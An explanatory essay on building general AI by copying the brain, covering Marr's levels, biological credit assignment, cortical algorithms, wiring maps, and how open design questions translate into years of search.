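# Brain-Inspired Routes to Artificial General Intelligence: How Long the Search Takes and How Much of the Brain Is Needed

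## What does it mean to build general AI by copying the brain, and what is disputed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that can learn and do the broad range of cognitive work that people do. One proposal for building it, called brain-inspired AGI, is to find out which algorithms give people their general intelligence, then write software that runs the same or closely related algorithms. Nobody has built such a system. Engineers built most of the leading AI systems of 2026 differently, by training very large neural networks to predict text.

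Researchers disagree about how long it would take to build general AI by copying the brain, and about whether copying the brain is necessary at all. Their answers depend heavily on what they mean by "general" and "copying".

### What counts as general

In a survey of the overlap between neuroscience, AGI research and brain-like hardware, Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe AGI as the mastery of core cognitive skills (learning, reasoning and adaptation), not as a perfect imitation of a human. They cite Tavares's argument that models like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, already generalise about as flexibly as a person of average intelligence. If we accept this definition and Tavares is right, AGI has existed since about 2023 and was built without reverse-engineering a brain.

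Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* defines AGI as a system with "humanlike adaptability and creativity". It also describes a test from Ben Goertzel of the AI company SingularityNET, which is whether you could put the machine through college. GPT-4 fails because its knowledge is fixed when training ends, so it can't take a course in October and build on it in November. Newer models may do better. But two people can agree about everything GPT-4 does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they may define AGI differently. Formal definitions and graded scales exist, but someone still has to choose among them.

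### Three degrees of copying

The most literal kind of copying is whole brain emulation. Researchers would scan one person's brain, record its cells and connections in fine detail, and simulate the whole brain on a computer. If it worked, the simulation would think as that person does and have the same memories. In principle, researchers could do this without understanding why the brain's structure produces intelligence.

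Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued in a 2011 MIT Technology Review article that even with a good brain scan, researchers would need to know how each component behaves before they could complete the model, and that they knew little about this. A picture of a synapse, the junction between two neurons, doesn't show how its strength changes with use. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen's argument step by step.

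A less literal project is to re-create the brain's algorithms, meaning the general procedures it uses to learn, predict and plan. People who talk about brain-inspired AGI usually mean this. The resulting machine would not be a copy of a particular person, but would start out knowing little and have to learn, as a child does. Engineers who reinvented the brain's algorithms without reading any neuroscience would end up with the same kind of machine.

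The loosest kind of copying puts a single idea from the brain into a system that may otherwise be nothing like a brain. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), writing from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, argued for this approach in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*. In a shorter summary, *AI and Neuroscience*, Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) wrote that the contribution of such ideas to recent progress is often overlooked.

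However, it is easy to overcount the ideas that AI has borrowed from neuroscience. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* goes through some of the standard examples. Convolutional neural networks, a common design for image recognition, draw partly on the discovery that the visual system processes a scene in a hierarchy of stages, but also on signal processing. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has its roots in control theory. Its well-known match with dopamine signals in the brain was a later convergence.

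### Marr's three levels

Researchers usually describe what a copy of the brain reproduces in terms that come from David Marr, a computational neuroscientist who worked on vision. In his book *Vision* (1982), he asked three questions about any system that processes information. In short, they are what the goal of the computation is and why it is appropriate, what representation and algorithm achieve it, and how a physical device can carry out the algorithm. Marr called these the computational, algorithmic and implementation levels. *Levels and kinds of explanation* quotes his questions in full.

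One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level, the register does addition, which suits the job because its rules match what shoppers expect. For example, the order in which items go through the till doesn't change the bill (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*). *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of University of Edinburgh course notes, describes the other two levels. The algorithm adds the least significant digits first and carries when the sum exceeds 9. To add 37 and 45, it computes 7 + 5 = 12, writes the 2, carries the 1, then computes 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, giving 82. The implementation is wires and transistors.

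A shopper who checks the bill in her head might instead move 3 from the 45 to the 37 and add 40 and 42. Her neurons do the same computation with a different algorithm. Philosophers call the possibility of doing one computation in different ways or on different hardware multiple realizability. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of picking the option with the highest expected value. A person can calculate the value of each option, use a rule of thumb, or imagine a few outcomes and average them, and any of these methods could run in neurons or in silicon. Brain-inspired AGI relies on this, because if engineers can extract an algorithm from the neurons that run it, they can run it on a chip.

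Whole brain emulation works at the implementation level. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) places biophysically detailed simulation of a whole brain at this level, and judges that solving everything there is likely to be many years away and computationally very inefficient. Re-creating the brain's algorithms works at the algorithmic level. Individual ideas borrowed from the brain can come from any level, and often come from the more abstract ones.

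Attention in neural networks is a good example of an idea from near the top. According to Scientific American, Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, was impressed by how people concentrate on one piece of information and block out the rest, and he and his co-workers built a similar filter into neural networks. They based it on a description of what attention does rather than on the brain's circuits. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* states that transformer attention, the later and now dominant form, does not derive from the brain's prefrontal and parietal circuits, though there may be structural parallels.

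Some philosophers of science doubt that the levels can be separated this cleanly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that "mechanists" regard levels as simplified views of one integrated mechanism, not as separate layers of explanation. The worry for someone building AI is that a feature of neurons that looks like an implementation detail might turn out to be part of the algorithm. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* raises this concern about safety in particular, because it is hard to predict which properties of the brain matter, and copying only the upper levels may miss crucial details.

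### Architecture, learning algorithm, search space

An AI system's architecture is its parts, how they connect and how they learn. The learning algorithm, which is part of the architecture, is the rule by which experience changes the system. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science places both the architecture and the learning algorithm of an artificial network at Marr's algorithmic level.

A learning algorithm is different from what a system learns by using it. A child's brain uses some method to learn French from the speech around her. Researchers who want to copy the brain's algorithms are mostly trying to reproduce that method, because software with the right method could learn French itself.

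The search space is the set of candidate designs that a project might have to consider before it finds one that works. It can grow very fast. If neuroscience leaves ten design questions open, with two plausible answers to each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* reports a related estimate by the neuroscientist Christof Koch, about understanding a brain rather than designing one. He estimated that working through the interactions among 2 million neurons of the visual cortex would take on the order of 10 million years.

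Koch also described a way around this problem. Electronic circuits contain enormous numbers of components, but engineers group them into modules that a person can study one at a time. Similarly, if a builder can settle each of the ten design questions separately, ten tests are enough, rather than 1,024 for all the combinations. Estimates of how long the search will take therefore depend a good deal on how far the brain divides into such modules.

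### The rival route

The main alternative to copying the brain is the large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Ku and colleagues describe the strategy behind these models as starting with a generic neural network and increasing its size and training data. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has an adjustable number called a weight. A modern LLM has billions of weights.

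The weights start out random, so the network's output is nonsense. Training software shows the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A procedure called backpropagation then calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and the software adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct token more likely. The software repeats this over a vast body of text. The usual architecture is the transformer, whose attention mechanism lets the network draw on earlier words in proportion to their relevance. To interpret a pronoun, for instance, it might give 80 percent of its attention to one noun and 20 percent to another. Companies then train the model further on examples of good answers, human ratings of its replies, and problems with checkable solutions, which is roughly how a text predictor becomes an assistant.

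Engineers choose an LLM's architecture and learning algorithm, but training produces the procedures it uses to answer questions. As a result, computer scientists now have systems that, as Ku and colleagues put it, they do not understand. Engineers do know a model's training objective, which can affect its errors. When experimenters asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because "30" appears more often in text. Newer models may not make this particular mistake, and people make odd errors too, but the result suggests that a system whose computational goal is predicting text may have a different pattern of strengths from a brain.

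### Four positions and two questions

According to the slow-search argument, the many open questions in neuroscience leave too many candidate designs for a quick success. In Allen's version, human-level AI would not arrive by 2045, partly because each advance in understanding the brain reveals a more complicated level underneath, an effect he called the "complexity brake".

The dispensable-details view is that much of the brain's complexity consists of evolutionary "ugly hacks" that an engineer can leave out. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who doubts that the brain route must take a century, defends a version of this view. He argues that builders need only the ingredients that make people generally intelligent.

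The full-function view holds that human-level generality requires the full range of human functions. Stanley Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis who tried to build a conscious computer, came close to this view when he told Scientific American that an artificial agent has to have "kind of a life", though he allowed that the agent could be a robot. He was talking about conscious machines, not AGI as such.

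The uneven-competence view is that AI may beat people in some fields while lacking general competence. In a comparison that fits this view, MIT neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher likens the brain to a Swiss Army knife and LLMs to a really great corkscrew. She had in mind models that knew the world only through text, and some later systems also take in images and sound.

The slow-search argument and the dispensable-details view mainly concern how long the brain route takes, and they differ on how much of the brain a builder has to work out before something works. The full-function and uneven-competence views bear more on whether anyone needs that route. If generality requires every human function, LLM developers will have to add whatever their systems lack, and the brain is one place to look for it. If AI can outperform people in many fields without being general, much of what people want from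 AGI may arrive without help from neuroscience. The full-function view also affects how long the brain route takes, because it gives a brain-inspired project more to copy.

How soon copying the brain could produce AGI is a separate question from how soon AGI will arrive by any route. Allen listed three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain, or engineering an equivalent from scratch. He argued that the first two would come too late, so he also had to argue that ordinary AI research would be slow. Someone could accept all his claims about neuroscience and still expect LLMs to lead to AGI soon, or could think the brain's algorithms are within easy reach but expect another route to get there first. AI Impacts found both parts of his case open to challenge, because his article makes qualitative claims about the pace of brain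 science and AI research without the comparable measures of progress that a dated forecast would need.

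## Which questions about the brain are still open, and which would a builder have to answer?

Neuroscientists want to know how the brain actually works, but someone building general AI from the brain's algorithms needs to answer only some of their open questions. A question matters to a builder if different answers would lead to different software and no existing method already does the job. Several famous puzzles in neuroscience don't meet both conditions, others do, and researchers disagree about some borderline cases.

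### How do synapses get the right correction signal?

The brain learns largely by changing the strength of its synapses, so after a mistake it has to work out which ones to change. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Surya Ganguli, a theorist at Stanford, illustrated it with a tennis example in Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018). When you hit the ball badly, you see the mistake only hundreds of milliseconds after the shot, and your brain must then determine which of its 100 trillion synapses to adjust.

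Artificial networks use backpropagation to work out each neuron's error from the errors of the neurons it feeds. Suppose neuron A feeds neurons B and C through weights of 0.5 and −2, and B's output was too high by 0.1 and C's by 0.3. A's error is 0.5 × 0.1 + (−2) × 0.3 = −0.55, multiplied by how steeply A's output responds to its input. The negative sign means that A should have been more active, mainly because A suppresses C. Each weight coming into A then changes in proportion to A's error and to the activity of the neuron at the other end.

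A real synapse onto A has no obvious way to get the number −0.55. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) points out that biological synapses change in response to local signals, whereas A's blame depends on what happens in all the neurons downstream. The backward calculation also needs the weights 0.5 and −2, which are stored in the synapses onto B and C. Connections in the cortex often, but not always, run in both directions, and nothing guarantees that their strengths match. A real neuron also either spikes or doesn't, so "how steeply A responds" has no useful value.

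In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of learning rules, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) describe practical difficulties with backpropagation. It can't start its backward pass until the forward pass has finished, and it has to store every neuron's activity in the meantime.

One way around the mismatch is to multiply the errors by fixed random weights. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) showed in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* that a network can still learn this way. In the example above, random weights of 0.9 and 0.4 would give A a blame of 0.21, which has the wrong sign. But as training goes on, the forward weights adapt until the random feedback points in roughly the right direction. Al Mubasher and Awad report that this method does badly at scale, reaching about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard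 test of recognising objects in photographs. A variant called Weight Mirror, which adjusts the feedback weights towards the forward ones, had an error rate of 23.4%, against 22.9% for backpropagation.

The correction may instead arrive at a separate part of the neuron. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, have a long dendrite (an input branch) extending far from the cell body. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, looked for teaching signals in these dendrites in six mice. They linked eight to ten neurons in each mouse to a screen, so that a striped pattern rotated towards a rewarded angle when one group was more active than the other. They therefore knew whether extra activity in each neuron helped or hurt performance, which nobody knows for a natural skill.

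When the error was shrinking, the dendrites of the helpful neurons showed larger signals than the activity of their cell bodies would predict, and the dendrites of the harmful neurons showed smaller ones. When the error was growing, the pattern reversed. This held in all six mice. Using light to activate inhibitory cells that dampen these dendrites disrupted learning. The results are good evidence against the idea that every neuron gets the same teaching signal. They are weaker evidence for backpropagation, because the dendritic signals tracked whether the error was rising or falling, not how large it was. Francioni and colleagues also caution that the signals may reflect moment-to-moment computation instead of instructions for changing synapses.

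*This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) argues that the brain doesn't need a separate error signal. On this account, the cortex spends about 100 milliseconds representing a prediction, then neural activity shifts when the actual outcome arrives. The size of each neuron's shift is its error. Because cortical areas excite each other in both directions, the shift spreads through the network and approximates what backpropagation would calculate.

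O'Reilly's main new evidence is an experiment by Jang and colleagues (2026) on connected neurons outside the living brain. When they drove both neurons at 25 pulses per second for 100 milliseconds and then at 50 pulses per second, the connection strengthened. The reverse order weakened it, and a steady rate of 25 or 50 left it unchanged. The lack of change at a steady 50 is hard to reconcile with the older Hebbian idea that neurons strengthen their connection when they are active together, because that condition involves the most joint activity. The results support O'Reilly's rule for a single synapse but don't show that a whole cortex uses it to approximate backpropagation.

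O'Reilly also rejects models in which dedicated neurons carry the errors, such as the one in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*. He thinks cortical neurons are too densely interconnected to keep predictions, outcomes and errors separate.

If O'Reilly is right that the brain approximates backpropagation, an engineer has little to change, because backpropagation runs well on today's chips. More generally, a builder who needs to work out how much each layer contributed to an error can start with backpropagation and test alternatives against it. Al Mubasher and Awad found no brain-like rule that matches backpropagation's scale and range of uses.

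It is harder to work out which earlier activity in a network caused a later error. Backpropagation does this by storing the network's activity at every step of a sequence and working backwards through the record. A machine that kept learning for years would have difficulty storing its whole history. In a rival method called e-prop, each synapse keeps a fading trace of its recent activity, and a later signal turns the trace into a change in the synapse's strength. Al Mubasher and Awad report that networks using e-prop learned to recognise speech sounds and play two Atari games, but did not perform as well as networks that store the sequence. If the brain has a better solution, it could change the machine's design a lot.

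### What does the repeated circuit in the cortex compute?

The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, consists of many similar six-layered columns of cells. Ganguli wrote in the Stanford HAI essay that researchers think these columns run variations on a single computation. If they do, a builder would have to work out one module instead of hundreds. But researchers don't agree on what the computation is.

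O'Reilly thinks the cortex learns to predict what will happen next. In his account, higher cortical areas send a prediction to part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and every 100 to 200 milliseconds a burst from a lower area overwrites it with the outcome. In predictive coding, an older theory, lower areas send only prediction errors upwards. O'Reilly objects that higher areas seem to represent the stimulus itself, not just the errors. Hierarchical temporal memory, developed by Jeff Hawkins and his co-workers, treats a column mainly as a memory for sequences.

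Overmann (2026), in *Creating Intelligence*, proposes that the cortex stores sets of active neurons and retrieves a whole set when it gets part of one. If a memory consists of neurons 3, 18, 40 and 77, then activity in 3 and 40 might be enough to reactivate the others. He proposes that the cerebellum, a separate structure at the back of the brain, runs a version of the same algorithm. He also argues that the algorithm is biologically plausible because it fits into 50 lines of code, but that's weak evidence, since many short programs have nothing to do with the brain.

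The answer a builder chooses here would change the design a great deal. A predictive-coding network sends errors up its hierarchy, while O'Reilly's sends its current interpretation in both directions. Overmann's has no adjustable numerical weights, so it would gain nothing from the graphics chips that run most current AI. Anyone trying to copy the cortical algorithm has to answer this question, but LLM developers avoid it by letting training determine the computations.

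### How does the brain add memories without losing old ones?

If you train an ordinary neural network on one task and then on another, it can lose the ability to do the first, because training on the second changes the weights that stored it. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. People forget too, but learning to drive doesn't make them forget how to swim.

Ganguli suspects that part of the answer lies inside the synapse. An artificial weight is a single number, whereas each synapse in the hippocampus, a region that stores recent events, contains a network of reactions among hundreds of types of molecule. Ganguli cites theoretical work in which synapses with a limited range of strengths need complicated internal dynamics for a neural network to store a reasonable number of memories. AI researchers have also tried more complex artificial synapses to reduce forgetting.

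Alternatively, the brain may protect old knowledge by learning at two speeds. O'Reilly describes evidence that synapses in the output layer of the hippocampus can change rapidly, using traces that last several seconds, and that these changes mostly fade. The slower-changing networks behind them keep their knowledge. In Overmann's account, memory lies in which connections exist, and learning switches new connections on. This suggests that a new memory needn't change the old ones, at least until the store fills up.

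A builder can program all of these and compare them. The basic test is to train a system on several tasks in a row and measure how well it still does the first one. Computers can also keep exact copies of old training examples and mix them in with the new ones, which brains probably can't do. So this question matters, but a builder may be able to answer it without knowing what the brain does.

### What does a single neuron compute?

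Most artificial networks treat a neuron as a point that adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. Al Mubasher and Awad note that in real pyramidal neurons, separate stretches of dendrite respond non-linearly to their inputs before the cell body combines the results. For example, a branch might respond only when two neighbouring inputs arrive together.

An engineer can get the same effect by putting a few point neurons in front of another one. If a cortical neuron does as much computation as, say, 1,000 artificial units, a machine with the brain's capacity will need much more hardware, but not necessarily a different algorithm. Dendrites would matter more if they carry the teaching signals, as the mouse experiment suggests. Al Mubasher and Awad describe a learning rule based on this idea that did well on small image collections, but nobody had shown it working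 on the full ImageNet test.

Spikes look less important than the learning rule. Engineers have trained spiking networks to about 86% accuracy on ImageNet using a version of backpropagation that replaces the spike's undefined slope with a smooth curve. A spiking network trained with a rule closer to the biology, which strengthens a synapse when its input fires just before the receiving neuron, got 95% on recognising handwritten digits, a much easier test. The comparison is rough because the networks also differed in size and design, but it suggests that the learning rule was the main limit on the second network's performance.

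### What do cell types, neuromodulators and glia add?

In 2023, researchers produced a cell atlas of the whole mouse brain from a survey of more than 32 million cells, according to SciTechDaily. The atlas lists the types of cell and where they are, but doesn't show what each type does. Some types clearly matter for learning. When Francioni and colleagues activated one type of inhibitory cell, the dendrites lost their information about reward and error. But a cell type's function may be something an engineer can write in a line of code, such as reducing the activity of a group of units, so a builder might need the function without the cell itself.

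Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that change the behavior of many neurons at once. Mark Harnett, who led the mouse study, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that learning from them works but is inefficient, because all the neurons get basically the same signal. The way these chemicals spread may make the signal more selective. *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2026) examines a rule in which a neuron's credit depends on the local concentration of a spreading chemical, so the neuron's position matters. In software, engineers can try both sending one signal to all units and sending different signals to different groups.

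Glia are the brain's main cells besides neurons. Scientific American's *Biggest Brain Map Ever Shows Mouse Neurons in Stunning Detail* reports about 82,000 neurons among more than 200,000 cells in one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Many of the others are glia. Steven Byrnes, in a footnote to *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, expects that removing glia would break many of the brain's computations. He also guesses that if glia had never existed, evolution would have found an equivalent circuit without them. If so, a builder could ignore them. He says he knows almost nothing about glia and is speculating.

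### What have wiring maps settled?

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Mapping the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* took more than ten years, according to Libertad Digital's *Recrean el mapa de las 166.000 neuronas de la mosca* (2026). Gerry Rubin, who was a graduate student at the laboratory that made the map, recalls in International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that the team gave up on computers after about two years and traced the neurons on photographic prints with coloured markers.

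Automated image analysis has made much larger maps possible. Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) mapped the brain of a female fruit fly in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the MICrONS Consortium (2025) recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse as it watched images, then mapped the wiring of the same cubic millimetre of tissue with an electron microscope. The tissue contains 524 million synapses, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*, though people have checked the tracing for only some of the neurons.

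Two larger fly maps followed in 2026, and both add the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’* covers the first, and WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* covers the second, which maps a male.

| Map | Published | Neurons | Synapses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
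| Roundworm | 1980s | 302 | – |
| Female fruit fly, brain | October 2024 | 139,255 | about 50 million |
| Mouse visual cortex, one cubic millimetre | April 2025 | about 82,000 | 524 million |
| Female fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | June 2026 | about 160,000 | – |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | September 2026 | 166,700 | over 300 million |

The male fly's synapse count comes from The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*. The count is six times the 2024 figure, though the male fly has only a fifth more neurons, so the two teams probably counted synapses differently.

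These maps have settled some anatomical questions. The June 2026 map shows that local circuits in the relevant body parts, rather than a central hub in the brain, control many of the fly's behaviours. The male map shows 289 neurons that only males have and 71 that only females have. Rubin's laboratory is now applying its methods to two small transparent fish.

Working out what a circuit computes has been harder. In *The Idea of the Brain*, the biologist Matthew Cobb describes a dispute between two models of how animals detect motion, one based on work with a weevil and the other on work with a rabbit. In 2017, researchers published the wiring of a motion-detecting circuit in the fly, including which synapses excite and which inhibit. According to Cobb, this still didn't show which model was right. Wiring maps can rule out some theories, though. If O'Reilly is right that the cortex doesn't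 keep errors in separate pathways, a sufficiently complete map of mouse cortex should show no such pathways.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many as the male fly's nervous system. Whole brain emulation would need a map on that scale, but copying only the brain's general learning procedure may not.

### Thirty neurons that nobody can fully explain

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about thirty neurons that drives rhythmic movements in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Researchers have long known how the neurons connect, so the ganglion is a good test of whether a wiring diagram is enough to explain a circuit.

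Cobb reports that Eve Marder's group and others still can't fully explain how even some small parts of the lobster circuit work, after decades of recording from the cells, studying their biology and modelling them on computers. In 1980 the neuroscientist Allen Selverston published an essay asking whether circuits of this kind were understandable, and Cobb thinks the situation has only become more complex since. The same neuron can show very different patterns of activity in different animals, and its composition and function can change over time. So a wiring diagram from one lobster leaves out much of what determines its rhythm, and a full account of that lobster might not fit the next one.

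Byrnes, who quotes these passages but says he hasn't checked their references, draws an encouraging lesson for builders. The ganglion's mechanism is very complicated, but its function is to produce a rhythm, which he says he could program in one line of Python. More broadly, he claims that anything useful the brain does has an input-output relation simple enough to program.

I think the example shows that you can replace a circuit without understanding how it works if you know what it is for. Everyone knew what the ganglion was for, but there is no agreed one-line description of what a column of cortex is for, and that is the part a builder most wants to copy.

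### Data-rich, theory-poor

Overmann calls neuroscience "notoriously data-rich but theory-poor". He writes that neuroscientists can describe a neurotransmitter in great detail but know very little about what the brain computes and even less about the algorithms it uses. Deca, Barry and Chakrabarty (2024) similarly complain in *Can we accurately bridge neurobiology to brain-inspired AGI* that no common framework can confirm or disprove findings across neurobiology, computational neuroscience, brain-like hardware and machine learning. An engineer who reads about a new property of dendrites often has no agreed way to tell whether it belongs in the design.

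*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, tested how much the standard methods of neuroscience can recover from good data. Jonas and Kording simulated the MOS 6502 in software, a chip with about 3,500 transistors that powered early home computers and games consoles. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so the methods' results could be checked. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours. They had its complete wiring diagram and the state of every transistor at every moment, which is more complete data than any neuroscientist has for any brain.

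They then disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study damage to parts of a brain, and found some whose loss stopped only one of the games. These transistors carry out basic operations, such as parts of an addition, that a particular game happens to depend on, so none of them is specifically a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of some transistors also tracked the brightness of the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Other analyses from neuroscience picked up real features, such as the chip's clock signal. The methods found plenty of structure but didn't reveal how the chip processes information, which an engineer would describe in terms of registers, arithmetic units and instructions.

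This is limited evidence about brains, because a chip doesn't learn and its parts and organisation are very unlike a brain's. Three video games are also a crude set of behaviours, and a good experimenter would design simpler tests to separate one operation from another. But the result counts against the hope that bigger datasets will reveal the brain's algorithms without better theories to test against the data. It's less of a problem for builders who start with a candidate algorithm and look for signs of it in the data, as O'Reilly does.

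### Sorting the questions

The table assumes a builder who wants the brain's general procedures, not a copy of a particular brain, and has ordinary computers. "By trial" means the builder can test known options without finding out which one the brain uses.

| Question | For the builder | Why | Disputed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does the repeated cortical circuit compute? | Must answer | Rival answers lead to very different software | Yes: a generic network might learn an equivalent |
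| How does learning link a result to causes long before it? | Must answer | Storing a machine's whole history would be impractical | Yes: existing methods may stretch far enough |
| How does learning assign blame across layers? | By trial | Backpropagation works and gives a standard to beat | Yes: Overmann would drop adjustable weights |
| How do new memories avoid overwriting old ones? | By trial | Several candidates exist, and the basic test is simple | Yes: Ganguli thinks complex synapses may be essential |
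| What do dendrites compute? | By trial | Several simple units can replace one complex neuron | Yes: dendrites may carry teaching signals |
| What do neuromodulators do? | By trial | Software can send signals to any group of units | Partly: the best way to target them is unclear |
| Why do neurons use spikes? | Can ignore | Networks without spikes perform well | Yes: spiking designs may save energy |
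| What is each cell type for? | Can mostly ignore | Code can replace many specialised cells | Yes: some types control learning |
| What do glia compute? | Can ignore | Other parts might do the same job | Yes: the case for ignoring them is mostly speculation |
| How exactly does a small circuit like the stomatogastric ganglion work? | Can ignore | A builder can program its known function directly | Yes, where the function is unknown |
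| What is the full wiring of a human brain? | Can ignore | A general learning procedure doesn't depend on one person's connections | Little, except for whole brain emulation |

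## How do open design questions turn into years of work?

Suppose a machine's design has N open questions, each with k plausible answers. A complete design picks one answer to each question, so there are kᴺ complete designs. The search time in years is the number of designs tried divided by the number of trials per year. Anyone who accepts the slow-search argument in effect assumes that there are far too many designs to search at any realistic rate of trials.

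As an illustration with invented numbers, ten questions with four answers each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 designs. At 1,000 trials a year, it would take about 1,049 years to try them all. If exactly one design works, builders who try them in random order will need about half that time on average. But the total is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | Trials | Time at 1,000 trials a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
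| Builders must try every combination | 1,048,576 | 1,049 years |
| The questions split into two groups of five, and builders can test each group separately | 2,048 | about 2 years |
| Only five of the ten questions matter | 1,024 | about a year |
| One design in a thousand works, and builders try designs at random | about 1,000 expected | about a year |
| Builders can test each question separately | 40 | about 15 days |

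In the last row, builders try four answers to one question while holding everything else fixed, keep the best, and move on to the next question. In the row above it, each trial has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, so builders should expect to need about 1,000 trials, with a 5% chance of still not having succeeded after 3,000.

Every row starts from the same ten open questions, so the number of open questions in neuroscience is a poor guide to how long the search will take. The search time depends as much on the rate of trials as on the number of trials. At ten trials a year, the 15-day search would take four years instead of 15 days, and the one-year searches would take about a century.

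Paul Allen expected each advance in neuroscience to reveal new complications, an effect he called the "complexity brake." By the same arithmetic, this would slow builders most if they had to search all combinations. An eleventh question with four answers would then add more than 3,000 years to the illustration, compared with four trials if they could test questions separately.

### Counting the answers

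In practice, it is hard to say how many answers a question has. For example, *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes rival accounts of how people work out what others are thinking. Children may build and test theories about other people, as a scientist would. They may instead imagine what they themselves would do in the other person's position. Or the brain may have a specialised module for understanding other people's thoughts.

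A builder can choose one of the three accounts or combine them. Cuzzolin's own principles draw on more than one, since they include learning continually from experience and starting with a simulation of oneself. If each account and each combination counts as an answer, the question has seven answers instead of three. Ten questions with three answers each give 59,049 designs, while ten with seven answers each give about 282 million.

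The right answer may also be missing from the list, in which case builders could test every design without finding one that works. Neuroscience could help by ruling out answers or suggesting new ones, but Cuzzolin judges that it can't yet strongly inform the design of a machine with this ability.

### When can builders test one question at a time?

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes an example from the economist Robin Hanson in which someone has to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, and the expected times to open them are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Opening all five should take about 111 hours.

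If the same 15 dials belonged to a single lock that opened only when every dial was right, there would be 10¹⁵ combinations. At the same 1,000 guesses an hour, the expected time would be over 100 million years. The separate locks are much quicker because each one opens when its own dials are right, so the picker knows when to move on to the next.

A builder also needs a way to measure partial success. For the question of how to add memories without losing old ones, that measure is the system's score on old tasks after it has learned new ones. The builder can use this score to settle the question if it improves when the memory mechanism improves, and if the best mechanism stays the best when other parts of the design change.

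Some parts may work only together. For example, Randall O'Reilly's proposed learning rule for the cortex relies on two-way connections and on a prediction that comes before the outcome. A builder who tried the rule in a network with one-way connections would see it fail, and might reject it even if it were correct. Testing every pair of questions would catch problems like this. Ten questions make 45 pairs, with 16 combinations of answers each, so this would take 720 trials, or about nine months in the illustration. Testing every group of three would take 7,680 trials, or nearly eight years. Even then, the tests work only if a system with two or three good parts scores better than a system with none.

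Long training runs also limit how many designs a project can test. If each design needs three months of training, a project must run about 250 at once to reach 1,000 trials a year. Builders usually get round this by testing small versions first, but small tests can mislead. Learning with fixed random feedback weights, for example, works on simple tasks but does badly at scale. Conversely, a design could look useless until it is large or has learned for a long time. If general intelligence shows up only after something like a childhood of experience, a builder may get no early sign that a design works.

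### Evolution found a design without understanding it

Evolution produced human intelligence without a plan or any knowledge of neuroscience. David Chalmers, Hans Moravec and others have therefore argued that engineers should be able to produce it too, and fairly soon. If they are right, the search can't be as hopeless as it looks from the largest number in the table.

Evolution didn't try every design. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived on Earth. DNA has four letters, so a stretch of 100 letters has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible versions. Baum concluded that evolution could not have relied on brute force. Natural selection can instead favor partial success, because an animal that is slightly better at finding food tends to leave more offspring, even if its brain is nothing like a human one.

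However, Shulman and Bostrom point out that Baum's calculation leaves out other planets. In one scenario they describe, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the other, there is no smooth path, workable algorithms are rare, and only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces it. In both, everyone who asks which scenario is true lives on a planet where evolution succeeded. So, according to this observer-selection objection, the fact that we evolved may not tell us which scenario we are in.

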